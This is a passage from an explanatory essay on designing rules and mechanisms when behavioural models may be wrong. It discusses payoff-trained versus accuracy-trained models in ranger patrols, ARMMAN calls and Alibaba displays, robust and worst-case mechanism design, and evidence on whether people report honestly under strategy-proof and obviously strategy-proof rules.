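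If the rangers lose whatever the poacher gains, the preference reverses. They should then overestimate the better site, because losing it would be worse. An analyst therefore can't correct a model trained for accuracy with a simple rule such as "when in doubt, guess low". The right direction depends on what the rangers want to protect, which is part of the payoff but not of the measure of fit. A further theorem extends this zero-sum case to poachers who tend to choose the better option but don't always do so. As their choices become more consistent, the possible loss approaches that of the rational case.

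### What happened with human attackers

Perrault and colleagues tested their method on real behaviour, using data from an earlier experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which people played the attacker. The data covered 44 games with 8 sites and 3 guards and 44 with 24 sites and 9 guards, with attacks by 30 to 45 people in each game. The researchers trained the same small neural network for accuracy and for payoff, then compared the patrols each version recommended in games they had held back.

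The payoff-trained model gave better protection in most comparisons, although its cross-entropy was 2 to 20 percent worse. With 24 sites, the advantage was statistically significant in nine of the eleven comparisons, which varied the amount of training data. With 8 sites, it was significant in only one. When the models had only five 8-site games to train on, the accuracy-trained model was significantly better.

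The researchers calculated what each new patrol would have earned, rather than having people play against it. They used the formula for attacks with a fixed value of *w*, and attractiveness values fitted to the games they had held back. They had made the same assumption about how patrols deter people when they trained the model. The result is therefore good evidence that payoff training helps if the formula is about right, but it doesn't test the formula.

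They also used simulations to look for why the payoff-trained model did better. It made smaller errors at the sites that mattered most to the rangers and larger ones elsewhere, while the accuracy-trained model's errors didn't vary with a site's importance. Better handling of uncertainty didn't explain the result, since the payoff-trained model's advantage was larger when the accuracy-trained model had predicted well.

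More data closed the gap in the simulations, where the network could learn the attackers' true preferences. It didn't in the human data, where people's choices also depended on things the network had no information about, such as where a site appeared on the screen. One would expect this pattern from Elmachtoub and colleagues' theorem on misspecified models.

### When accuracy is enough

Researchers on security games had already noticed that accurate models could recommend poor patrols. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, explained this by working out what data are needed for accuracy to guarantee a good defence. They prove a limit on how far the fitted model's recommended patrol can fall short of the best one. The proof assumes that a small change in patrols causes only a small change in attacks. It also requires the data to include enough patrols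 close to the best one and enough close to the recommended one.

The conditions fail badly if the rangers have always used one patrol plan. A model can then predict attacks under that plan almost perfectly, and score very well on new data from the same park, while being wrong about every other plan. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording attacks under many different patrol plans rather than recording a large number of attacks under only a few plans.

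Their guarantee also improves slowly with more data. Part of the possible shortfall depends on the cube root of the prediction error, so halving that part means cutting the error to an eighth. In data on poaching from a national park in Uganda, the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. At that rate, halving this part of the shortfall would take 64 times as much data, even if the model can represent the poachers' behaviour exactly. This is a worst case, and real patrols may do much better, but rangers with 655 recorded attacks in a year can't assume that theirs will.

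Liu gives related advice for cases where the decision has a clear switching point. The driver should collect data on days when *x* is between 0 and 2, because observations above 4 improve the fit but don't affect the choice of road. Rangers who have no idea which patrol is best can't target their data collection like this, so they need varied data first. Once they have narrowed the choice to two or three plans, they can concentrate on data that helps distinguish between them.

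### A simple model of shoppers

The largest test of a less accurate model took place on Alibaba's online marketplaces in March 2018. *Customer Choice Models vs. Machine Learning* (Feldman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of choosing six products for a page that customers reach by collecting a seller's discount coupon. A typical seller has between 100 and 2,000 products to choose from.

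Alibaba's existing system used machine learning to predict the probability that a customer would buy each product. It multiplied this by the price and displayed the six products with the highest results. The researchers' alternative was the multinomial logit, a simple model of choice that McFadden had brought into practical use in the 1970s. In this model, the probability that a customer buys product *j* from a display *S* is

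P(j | S) = vⱼ / (1 + Σ vᵢ)

where vⱼ measures how much the product appeals to the customer, the sum runs over all products in the display, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. Adding a product to the display makes the sum larger, so every other product sells less. Alibaba's predictor gave each product the same probability whatever appeared beside it.

As a smaller example, suppose a shop has room for two of three coats. Coat A costs 200 and has an appeal of 0.5, coat B costs 90 and has an appeal of 2, and coat C costs 150 and has an appeal of 0.5. In the past, customers saw each pair equally often.

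| Coat | Price | Average share who bought it when displayed | Price × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20% | 39 |
| B | 90 | 57% | 51 |
| C | 150 | 20% | 29 |

A shop that relies on these averages will display A and B and earn 80 per customer. It would earn 87.50 if it displayed A and C, because B is so popular that it takes customers away from the more expensive coat. The averages are already exactly right, so the shop can't find the better display by improving them. It needs a model of what customers do when a coat is missing.

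### What the Alibaba experiment found

The experiment covered 10,421,649 visits in one week. The working paper, *Customer Choice Models versus Machine Learning*, shows three groups of about 3.5 million visits each. In the first, customers saw displays based on the simple model, which used the 25 most informative features of customers and products. In the second, the displays were based on machine learning with the same 25 features. In the third, they came from Alibaba's full system, which used hundreds of features.

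| Method | Revenue per visit (RMB) | Visits with a purchase | Average price paid (RMB) | Purchases where the model's top choice was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, 25 features | 5.17 | 2.39% | 216 | 36% |
| Machine learning, 25 features | 4.04 | 1.96% | 206 | 75% |
| Machine learning, all features | 5.16 | 2.49% | 207 | 78% |

With the same features, the simple model earned 28 percent more per visit. Customers bought more often and bought more expensive products.

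The accuracy scores in the last column are less reliable than the revenue figures. Feldman and colleagues could score each method only on the displays it had produced, and some displays make the customer's choice easier to guess than others. They caution readers against relying on the exact figures. In a separate comparison, they tested both kinds of model on the same past sales from ten large sellers. Machine learning was more accurate for all ten, averaging 81 percent against 69 percent, a smaller difference than in the experiment. The simple model therefore did predict worse, but probably by less than the gap measured in the experiment.

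Feldman and colleagues attribute the result to substitution, meaning that customers who don't find their favourite product may settle for another. Their simple model, the multinomial logit, represented substitution, while Alibaba's model did not. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the researchers also estimated the two models differently. But the multinomial logit assumes that each customer buys at most one product, so its account of substitution should work least well for sellers whose customers often buy several in one visit. Its advantage was smaller for those sellers.

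The simple model did well because it described substitution, the response on which the choice of display depended. The accuracy measure tested only how well a model predicted which of six products a customer would choose once the display was fixed. A model that described substitution and also predicted these choices better would presumably have led to displays that earned even more. The researchers fitted the simple model by maximum likelihood, apart from a scaling factor that they chose by testing several values, so its success is not evidence for training models on payoffs.

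More information could also make up for not modelling substitution. With hundreds of features, machine learning earned as much as the simple model did with 25. In September 2018, the researchers gave both methods all the features and compared them for five days. The simple model's lead was now 3.37 percent, so a company that had read only about the 28 percent lead would have expected far too large a gain. The smaller lead was still enough for Alibaba to adopt the simple model for most customers in this setting, and the published paper estimates that it raises annual revenue by 87 million RMB.

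### Trials of payoff-trained models

Decision-focused learning has had few field tests. The most direct one comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many women stop listening, so health workers phone some of them each week to encourage them to continue. ARMMAN has far too few workers to call everyone.

*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 9,000 women in three groups of 3,000. One group received no calls. In each of the others, health workers called 300 women a week for six weeks, following a schedule based on a model of who would start or stop listening with and without a call. The researchers had trained one model for accuracy and the other for the estimated amount of listening its schedule would produce. The group without calls had 1,765 drops in listening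 over the weeks of the study. The accuracy-trained model's schedule prevented 181 drops, or 10 percent of that total, and the other model's schedule prevented 560, or 31 percent.

The researchers had to estimate how untried schedules would have performed. A common method uses past cases in which the old schedule happened to make the same choice as the new one. If health workers used to call one woman in ten at random, each woman they called can stand for ten in the calculation. The method gives no information about kinds of women whom nobody ever called, for the same reason that rangers can't learn how other patrol plans would perform by using only one.

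Poor prediction does not explain the accuracy-trained model's poor result. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), which introduced the method behind the trial, found that in every setting tested, accuracy training gave the lowest prediction error but payoff training gave better schedules. The payoff-trained schedule called women earlier in pregnancy and called fewer of those who had already given birth (2.8 against 13 percent). Payoff training had a larger advantage when there was less training data.

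A newer system helps the government of Sierra Leone distribute free medicines. According to *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026), consumption rose by 19 percent in five randomly selected districts that used the system. The government has since extended it to the whole country, where it serves about two million women and young children and costs 30 dollars a month to run. But the 19 percent measures the benefit of having this system rather than none, so a system trained for accuracy might have achieved some or most of it.

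Verma and colleagues write that evidence from practical use remains limited. The theory is also incomplete. Liu reports that researchers have statistical guarantees for only a small class of problems, mainly those where the payoff is a simple weighted sum and the designer knows in advance which designs are possible. Many design problems in constitutions, contracts and public services fall outside that class.

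### What payoff training gives up

A payoff-trained model suits the payoff it was trained on but may be useless for another. Suppose the librarian trains a model while books are worth 100. Every estimate above 2 percent earns the same, so training might stop at 10 percent even though borrowers keep 5 percent. If the library later starts lending books worth 30, the model will wrongly recommend a deposit for them, as the 10 percent model did before. A model fitted for accuracy would have settled near 5 percent and led to the right decision for both kinds of book. An organisation therefore has good reason to aim for accuracy if it will use one model for many decisions or doesn't yet know which decisions it will face.

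The same problem can arise when circumstances change but the payoff stays the same. The payoff-trained patrol model was least accurate at the sites that mattered least. If the animals moved to those sites, the rangers would be relying on the model's least accurate predictions. The transfer tests by Andrews and colleagues didn't include payoff-trained models, so they don't show how serious it is.

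Payoff training can also waste data. The payoff depends on the model only through the design it recommends, so most of the detail in people's behaviour doesn't affect training. Liu explains that this helps when the model is misspecified, because it reserves the model's limited flexibility for the behaviour that affects the design. If the family of models includes the true model, the lost detail would have been useful, and ordinary fitting learns faster.

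Finally, the analyst needs a payoff worth maximising. ARMMAN's model counted a woman as engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds in a week. Training on this measure directs calls to the women whose listening will change most, who may not be the women whose health will benefit most. The researchers therefore ran a larger study with 34,453 women and asked about their use of iron, folic acid and calcium supplements after giving birth. They report significant improvements in health behaviour, which suggests that the measure was reasonable. Few organisations check whether their measure tracks the outcome they want. An estimate based on old records can also miss changes in motives like those caused by the Haifa fine, and training a model on that estimate would build the mistake into the design.

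### Language models as simulated people

A language model that could imitate people well would give designers another way to estimate how well untried designs would work. They could describe a new fine or default option to the model and see what the simulated people did. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than established psychological models did. It also predicted well when the researchers changed the story or the structure of a task.

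Those results are about prediction. The paper didn't use Centaur to choose a rule or a display and then measure how real people responded, so it doesn't show whether a designer would do better with Centaur than with a simpler model. The same question remains for any successor whose developers report only how well it predicts. On Alibaba, the method with better predictions earned less, which nobody could have known from its accuracy.

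Searching through many simulated designs also makes a designer likely to overestimate the one that looks best. Suppose a designer simulates 100 equally good designs, and the estimate of each payoff has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 too high on average, because it is the one with the largest positive error. A simulation can therefore be accurate for the average design and still be badly wrong about the one the designer chooses. Running the simulation more times won't remove errors that arise because the simulated people consistently differ from real people, for example in how much they resent being checked.

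A suitable test would resemble the Alibaba experiment. Researchers would choose one design using a language model and another using a simpler model of behaviour, assign people at random to the two designs, and compare the payoffs. They would also need to include designs unlike any in the training data, because designers most need simulations for those.

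## Choose rules that lose little when the model is slightly wrong

A designer who cannot test a rule in advance can still work out how much would be lost if the model behind it were slightly wrong. The loss can be large even when the model is nearly right, because optimal rules tend to leave people almost indifferent between the choice the designer wants and one that is much worse for the designer. A small error in the model can therefore lead many of them to make the worse choice. Economists have found several ways to limit the loss, but most of them do worse than the optimal rule if the model turns out to be right.

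### Why optimal menus are fragile

A seller may offer a menu of products and prices without knowing what each customer would pay. If a customer clearly prefers the product meant for her, the seller can charge a little more for it and she will still buy it. A seller who maximises profit therefore raises prices until each kind of customer is only just willing to buy the intended product rather than another product or nothing.

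*Sellers with misspecified models* (Madarász and Prat, 2017) shows that even slight errors about customers' preferences can then cause large losses. Its early version, *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (2010), contains an example that we can retell with shoes. A shop sells standard and fitted shoes, which cost nothing to make. Every customer would pay 20 for a standard pair, and half would pay no more for a fitted one. The other half have foot sizes spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, and those with larger feet care more about fit. A customer of size *x* would pay 20 + 80*x* for a pair made exactly for her. A pair of size *s* is worth less to her by 160 times the gap between *x* and *s*.

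If the shop could fit everyone exactly and charge each customer her full value, it would earn 40 per customer on average. But in its model, every customer has one of 241 evenly spaced sizes. The best menu under this model charges 20 for a standard pair and 20 + 80s for a fitted pair of size *s*. A customer of size 0.501 would find that the pair of size 0.5 fits almost perfectly, but it costs 60 and is worth only 59.92 to her, so she buys the standard pair and the shop earns 20 instead of 60.

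The same thing happens with every customer whose size is not on the list, so the shop earns 20 per customer, half of what it could. Doubling the number of sizes would make the model more accurate but wouldn't raise revenue.

The loss is large because these customers switch to a product that earns the shop far less. If the only tempting alternative were the next size down, at almost the same price, the shop would lose little from a switch. Economists can sometimes rule out costly switches when customers differ in only one respect, but such switches are common when customers differ in several.

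### Sharing the profit with the customer

Madarász and Prat propose a repair in two steps. The seller first computes the menu that would be best if the model were true. She then gives the customer a fixed share of the profit on each product by lowering its price. If the share is τ (tau), a product with price *p* and cost *c* now sells for

p − τ · (p − c)

With a share of 10 percent, the standard pair costs 18 and the fitted pair of size 0.5 costs 54. The customer of size 0.501 now gains 5.92 from the fitted pair and only 2 from the standard pair, so she buys the fitted one. The shop earns about 36 per customer.

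The more profitable product needs the larger discount, because taking 5 off every price would have left her choice between the two pairs unchanged. Madarász and Prat prove that any method that starts from the model's best menu and adjusts prices without giving more profitable products larger discounts can lose an amount that does not shrink to zero, however accurate the model becomes.

To choose the share, the seller needs a limit on how wrong the model can be. All amounts here are fractions of the largest profit possible on any sale. Let ε be the greatest distance between a real customer and the modelled customer who represents her, and let *K* be the most that a customer's value for a product can change per unit of distance. The real and modelled customers' values for any product then differ by at most *K*ε.

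Suppose the modelled customer would buy product A at the original prices, while the real customer buys B at the discounted ones. If B earns the seller less than A, by an amount *g*, the discounts have made A more attractive relative to B by τg. The real customer can still prefer B only if the errors in the two values outweigh this, so τg is at most 2Kε, and *g* is at most 2Kε/τ. The discount itself costs the seller at most τ. Compared with the profit that the model predicted, therefore,

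loss ≤ τ + 2Kε/τ

A larger share costs more in discounts but prevents worse switches. The sum is smallest when

τ = √(2Kε)

which limits the loss to 2√(2Kε). If *K* is 1 and ε is 0.005, the best share is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. With a share of 0.05 or 0.2, the limit would be 0.25.

The truly best menu could also earn more than the model predicts for its own best menu. Madarász and Prat apply the same argument to the truly best menu and show that this difference adds at most another 2√(2Kε) to the loss. The total loss is therefore at most 4√(2Kε), or 0.4 in this case.

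These formulas come from the 2010 version. The abstract of the published article describes the same repair, with a fixed share of profit, and reports that the loss is bounded and falls smoothly to zero as the model approaches the truth.

The bound is very cautious. In the shoe shop, values are wrong by at most 0.5 and the largest possible profit on a sale is 100, so Kε is 0.005, as in the case above. The bound allows a loss of 40 per customer, which is everything the shop could earn, but the actual loss is 4. The shop would have to cut the error to a hundredth of its current size to bring the bound down to 4, because the bound depends on the square root of the error. If every customer did have one of the 241 sizes, the discount would give up a tenth of the profit without any benefit.

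### Payments that only just cover the effort

The same problem arises when a designer pays for honest work. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes two workers who label pictures as showing a cat or a tiger, which are equally common. Looking at a picture takes a worker 0.1 units of effort. Nobody knows the right answer, so the designer pays each worker when the two labels agree and charges each the same amount when they differ.

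If both workers look carefully and are right 90 percent of the time, they agree on 82 percent of pictures. A payment of 5/32, about 0.16, then gives each an average of 0.1, which equals the cost of looking. A worker who guesses gets an average of zero. No cheaper scheme would get them to look, so this one is optimal.

| Payment for agreeing, charge for differing | Average pay at 90% accuracy | Average pay at 80% accuracy | Lowest accuracy at which looking is worthwhile |
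|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 90% |
| 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 66% |

If the workers are right only 80 percent of the time, they earn less from the optimal payment than looking costs them, so they have no reason to take part. A payment of 1 still works, but if the original estimate was right, the designer pays more than six times as much as necessary. A designer who is sure that accuracy is at least 80 percent can protect against a wrong estimate for much less by using the middle row.

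Underpaying also makes the mistake harder to correct, because labels from workers who guess can't be used to estimate the workers' accuracy. Han and colleagues therefore start by checking labels against answers from an outside source, with payments large enough to make honesty worthwhile. They then estimate how the workers' labels are related and reduce the safety margin as the estimate improves. The total overpayment grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so the overpayment per task shrinks towards zero. The cost of the margin is roughly proportional to the error it allows for when that error is small, but the method provides no guarantee for errors above a certain size.

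### Designing without a full model

Designers can also assume less from the start. In *worst-case mechanism design*, they state what they know, let everything else vary, and choose the mechanism with the best worst-case result (maximin). *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) surveys this work and uses an auction to show why it is needed.

A seller has one object and two possible buyers, who each know only their own value for it. Half of the time, the values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The rest of the time, they are identical. The seller can collect everything the object is worth, which is 0.58 on average. Each buyer reports a value, and the higher one buys at the price she reported. Both must also accept a side bet that pays each of them 1 if the reports match and costs each of them 1 if they differ. A buyer breaks even on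 the bet if she reports honestly and is certain to lose it if she lies.

But if the buyers believe their values match only 40 percent of the time, each expects to lose 0.2 on the bet and stays away, so the seller earns nothing. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. With a minimum price of 0.5, this auction would earn about 0.40 in either case. Bidding honestly is each buyer's best strategy, whatever the buyers believe about each other. Nobody proposed the side bets for practical use, but they show how much a theoretically optimal auction can depend on beliefs the seller cannot check.

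In a 2005 paper, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris studied what a designer can achieve without knowing participants' beliefs about one another, including their beliefs about other people's beliefs. They held fixed the preferences that participants might have and the outcomes the designer wants, and let these beliefs vary freely. A strategy-proof mechanism is safe against this uncertainty, but it isn't always necessary. Carroll gives an example, based on theirs, that resembles planning an event. The figures show how much each person values each outcome.

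| Outcome | Ann, if she likes the town | Ann, if she likes the country | Ben, if he prefers early | Ben, if he prefers late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, early | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hall, late | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Theatre, early | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Theatre, late | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Farm, early | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Farm, late | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The planner wants to use the farm only if Ann likes the country, and to hold the event on Ben's preferred date. Suppose both report their preferences and a fixed rule selects the outcome. To stop a town-loving Ann from gaining by claiming to like the country, the rule has to select the hall when Ben reports "early" and the theatre when he reports "late". But if Ben prefers early, he will then report "late", because the late theatre is worth 2 to him and the early hall only 1, so no strategy-proof rule gives the planner what she wants.

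Letting Ann choose the venue and Ben then choose the date is enough. Ben chooses his preferred date whatever the venue. If Ann likes the town, she chooses the hall if she expects Ben to prefer early, and the theatre if she expects him to prefer late. Either way she expects at least 0.5, which is more than the farm offers. Ann has to predict Ben's choice, but the planner doesn't need to know her prediction.

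Bergemann and Morris also found fairly restrictive conditions under which only a strategy-proof mechanism works whatever the participants believe. Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely later reached a similar result for auction revenue. Under a condition on how buyers' values are distributed, a seller who judges auctions by their revenue under the worst-case buyer beliefs can do no better than the best strategy-proof auction.

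### Why a simple share of output can be best

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) applies the worst-case approach to a firm that knows only some of a worker's options. The firm knows that he will choose whichever option leaves him best off, and it cannot pay him a negative amount. He may have any number of options the firm doesn't know about, which could require any amount of effort and have any effect on output.

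Suppose the firm knows of one job, which costs the worker 10 in effort and produces 60 or 20 with equal odds, for an average of 40. If his only alternative is to do nothing, one of the best contracts pays him 20 when output is 60 and nothing otherwise. His average pay just covers his effort, and the firm keeps 30 on average. But suppose he also knows a method that costs him 9 and produces 60 or nothing with equal odds. He prefers it because it takes less effort and the bonus is just as likely, and the firm's average profit falls to 20. With a slightly worse surprise, the firm could end up with nothing.

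Now suppose the firm pays him half of whatever he produces. The known job leaves him with 10 after his effort, so he will choose something else only if it pays him at least 10 on average. His output must then average at least 20, so the firm's half must average at least 10.

| Contract | Firm's profit if the model is right | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 20 for an output of 60 | 30 | 0 |
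| Bonus of 35 for an output of 60 | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Half of output | 20 | 10 |

Carroll proves that, under very general conditions, a linear contract like this one, which pays a constant fraction of output, gives the best guarantee. The firm knows only a minimum for the worker's average pay, but a linear contract keeps pay and profit in a fixed ratio, so this minimum also sets a minimum for profit. Other contracts generally link the two less tightly. The firm still needs some knowledge of its workers, because the best fraction depends on the job it knows about. If the model was right, the guarantee in this example costs the firm 10, a third of its profit.

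Other simple rules have a similar explanation. Carroll describes a model by Alexander Frankel in which a school lets a teacher assign grades. The school knows that the teacher wants to give better students higher grades, but not how generous he wants to be. The school does best in the worst case by telling him how many of each grade to give. He can then use what he knows about the students but can't inflate the grades. Such results may help explain why these rules are common, even if no firm or school has calculated a worst case.

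### Guarantees that fail just outside the assumed set

A worst-case guarantee covers only the possibilities that the designer allowed for. In *Robust Robustness*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) found that many published guarantees collapse when the truth lies just outside those possibilities. Suppose a seller knows only that the median customer values a product at 100. Her best guarantee comes from charging 100, because at least half of the customers will buy and she will earn an average of at least 50 per customer. But if the median is actually 99.99, half of the customers might value the product at nothing and the rest at 99.99, in which case nobody would buy and she would earn nothing.

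They call a guarantee robust if it still approximately holds for every distribution close to the assumed set. Moving customers' values slightly counts as a small change. Several well-known results fail this test, including some on pricing, persuasion and the delegation of projects. The designer usually finds the best mechanism by working out the most harmful distribution, which often puts everyone at a few exact points. The mechanism then leaves some of those people just willing to take part, so, as in the shoe shop, they refuse if their value is slightly lower.

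This finding weakens a common argument for worst-case design. Brooks and Du, who survey mechanisms designed for the most difficult information environments, argue that this approach tends to produce simple rules that also work well in other environments. Ball and Kattwinkel in effect reply that a rule may be simple only because the worst case it was designed for is so simple. Their criticism doesn't apply to every simple rule. Carroll's linear contracts pass the test as long as the worker gets some share of output, although a firm can sometimes guarantee itself more by choosing the share at random.

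Their remedy is to enlarge the assumed set to include every distribution within a small distance *r*, and then find the best guarantee again. One suitable measure of distance is the average amount by which customers' values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If *r* is 0.5 in the example, the best fixed price is 90. In the worst case, half of the customers value the product at nothing, 45 percent value it at 100, and 5 percent value it at just under 90, because an average movement of 0.5 is enough to bring that 5 percent down from 100. The 45 percent still buy, so the seller earns at least 40.5 per customer. If the median really is 100, this protection lowers her guarantee from 50 to 45.

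The seller must still choose *r*, but the guarantee now changes gradually with *r*. If the listed models put customers only at 0 and 100, the penalty used by Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues would not give this protection, because it would be infinite for any distribution with customers at 99.99.

### Using a model without trusting it

A designer may have good reason to think an estimate is roughly right without fully trusting it. In *Robust Procurement Design*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2025) propose using the estimate to break ties. A buyer first lists every mechanism that gives the best possible guarantee, then chooses the one with the highest expected payoff under her estimate.

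Suppose a public agency buys from a single seller whose cost per unit could be anything from 20 to 60. The agency estimates that all costs in this range are equally likely. An extra unit is worth 100 − *q* to the agency when it already has *q* units. If it trusts the estimate, the standard solution, published by David Baron and Roger Myerson in 1982, is to buy 120 − 2*c* units from a seller with cost *c*. The agency then buys 80 units if the seller's cost is 20 and none if it is 60. It buys so little when the cost is high so that a low-cost seller has less reason to pretend that his costs are high.

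That saving is worth little if most sellers actually have high costs. Mishra and colleagues show that the agency should keep the standard solution but never buy less than the amount that would be efficient to buy from the most expensive seller, 40 units in this example.

| Rule | Expected payoff if the estimate is right | Payoff if the seller's cost is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard solution | 1,067 | 0 |
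| Standard solution with a minimum of 40 units | 933 | 800 |
| A single offer to buy 40 units for 2,400 | 800 | 800 |

The minimum reduces the agency's expected payoff by an eighth if the estimate was right. An agency that considered only the worst case could instead choose the single offer, which gives the same guarantee but loses another 133.

If the agency also doubts how much the goods are worth, it may need to buy less from sellers with intermediate costs. Such doubts can also change whether a government should regulate a monopoly by setting its price or its quantity. Setting the price is better when the government fully trusts its model, because output then adjusts to demand. When the government doubts its model, either can be better, depending partly on whether demand is more uncertain at high or low prices.

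The agency's guarantee of 800 has the weakness that Ball and Kattwinkel identified. A seller with a cost of 61 would lose money by supplying 40 units for 2,400, so he would refuse and the agency would get nothing. If the agency planned for costs of up to 62, the minimum would be 38 units at 62 each. The seller would then accept, but the guarantee would fall to 722.

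## Choose rules that people can follow without expert reasoning

The shoe shop and the public agency were unsure what people valued, but both assumed that people would work out which choice was best for them, which many real participants don't do. A designer who is unsure how well people reason can look for rules that make the best choice easy to see, or expect particular mistakes and design for them.

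### Why honesty is safe in a second-price auction

Suppose a bidder values an object at 40 in a sealed-bid second-price auction, where bids are secret and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Her gain depends on her own bid and the highest rival bid.

| Highest rival bid | She bids 30 | She bids 40 | She bids 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 35 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

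Bidding 30 makes her miss a good purchase when a rival bids 35. Bidding 50 changes the result only when she would have to pay more than 40. The same reasoning applies to every other bid, so an honest bid of 40 is best whatever her rivals do, and the auction is strategy-proof.

The midpoint rule for Erika's piano is much harder to use. Erika's best price depends on what Peter will name, which depends on what he expects her to name, and so on without end. Li doubts that inexperienced people could find the equilibrium this way. In the second-price auction, the designer doesn't seem to need a model of such beliefs. William Vickrey, who analysed this auction in 1961, expected it to save bidders "mental strain".

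Bidders must still see that honest bidding is best. The argument is short once somebody has drawn up the table, but bidders have to think of it themselves.

### How often people misreport

John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin tested this in 1987 by telling each subject how much cash a virtual prize was worth to them. If everyone bids honestly, the price equals the second-highest value. According to Li, the price matched that value in no more than 20 percent of the sealed-bid auctions, and prices were still far off after 30 rounds. The price matched in 76 percent of the ascending auctions, where the price rises until only one bidder is left.

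Many school systems use a strategy-proof procedure called *deferred acceptance*. Each student applies to the first school on her list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next school on their lists. A full school drops a provisional applicant if one with higher priority applies. Places become final when there are no more applications. A student can safely list an ambitious school first, because if it rejects her, she still gets her second choice whenever she would have got that school by listing it first.

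American medical graduates find their first jobs through a version of this procedure that is strategy-proof for practical purposes. In a survey, 17 percent of applicants said they had submitted an untruthful list. When Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek had recent applicants use the same algorithm with money at stake, 23 percent misreported their preferences.

Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, ran the first laboratory experiment on school choice with parents. Groups of 18 competed for 18 places at seven schools, and a parent who got the school at the top of her assigned preferences earned £55. Only 26 percent of parents submitted an honest list under deferred acceptance, although 88 percent had passed a quiz on the rules within ten minutes. University students did about as badly, at 22 percent. Earlier experiments found honesty rates from 16 to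 over 90 percent, so a designer can't take a standard error rate from the literature. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), an experiment with 1,022 participants, also found substantial misreporting under deferred acceptance.

### Confusion, distrust or fear of disappointment

Parents who pass a quiz may know the rules without seeing what follows from them, but simple confusion doesn't fit all the evidence. In the experiment by Freer and colleagues, people who scored higher on a reasoning test misreported more often. When priority guaranteed them a place at their favourite school, only 4 percent of parents failed to list it first, against 33 percent of students. Much of the parents' misreporting therefore looks deliberate, even though it could not help them.

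Some participants may not believe that reporting their true preferences is safe. The American medical match once told applicants that it was, although its algorithm at the time sometimes rewarded misreporting. Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auctions. Li thinks both were genuine mistakes, but they show why a sensible person might discount such assurances. Israel's clearinghouse for master's degrees in psychology gave applicants a lecture demonstrating that honesty was best, but some still ranked a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one.

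Fear of disappointment, a form of *loss aversion*, may also explain why some students don't rank schools honestly. Suppose a student values her dream school at 100 and her local school at 60. She is sure of a place at the local school and has a 10 percent chance of one at her dream school. Honest ranking raises her expected value from 60 to 64, but it also gives her a 90 percent chance of being disappointed. If disappointment reduces the value of her outcome by more than about 4.4, she does better to list the local school first. Doing so is then not a mistake, and explaining the procedure again would not change her list.

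These explanations call for different remedies. A designer can address distrust with rules that participants can check for themselves, and confusion with simpler choices. Confusion is the most plausible of the three explanations in the auctions. A bidder who suspected he would have to pay his own bid would bid less than his value, but subjects in sealed-bid second-price auctions tend to bid more.

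### Making the best choice obvious

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains precisely why the ascending auction is easier. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where someone might first depart from it, the worst possible result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if everyone has such a strategy.

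In a clock auction, a displayed price rises steadily, and bidders can quit at any time but can't return. Suppose again that a bidder values the object at 40, and the price has reached 30. If she quits now, she wins nothing and pays nothing. If she stays and plans to quit at 40, that is the worst that can happen, so staying is at least as good whatever her rivals plan to do. Once the price is above 40, she can't gain by staying, so she should quit.

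The same test fails for sealed bids. The worst result of bidding 40 is to win nothing, while the best result of bidding 50 is to win at a very low price. To see that 40 is the better bid, she has to notice that whenever 50 would win cheaply, 40 would win at the same price. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person could recognise it as best without this case-by-case matching, knowing only which results each choice might lead to.

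He tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. He compared the two standard auctions, and also compared two ways of sharing out four cash prizes. In one, everyone ranked the prizes, and a computer assigned them by going through the lists in order of priority. In the other, people took turns picking from the remaining prizes. He also repeated the prize experiment with 404 people who took part only once, for stakes twelve times as high.

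| Measure of error | Strategy-proof only | Obviously strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in auction price, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average error in auction price, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize games with the wrong result, repeated play | 36% | 7% |
| Prize games with the wrong result, played once | 40% | 8% |

If everyone bid honestly, the winner of an auction would gain about $4 on average, which is less than the average error in the sealed-bid auctions. People also made fewer errors with the clock in an unfamiliar variant of the auctions, which suggests that familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports the same ordering of auction formats for language models. Loss aversion might explain part of the difference in the prize games, since someone who picks from the remaining prizes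 doesn't have to give up hope of getting an uncertain one.

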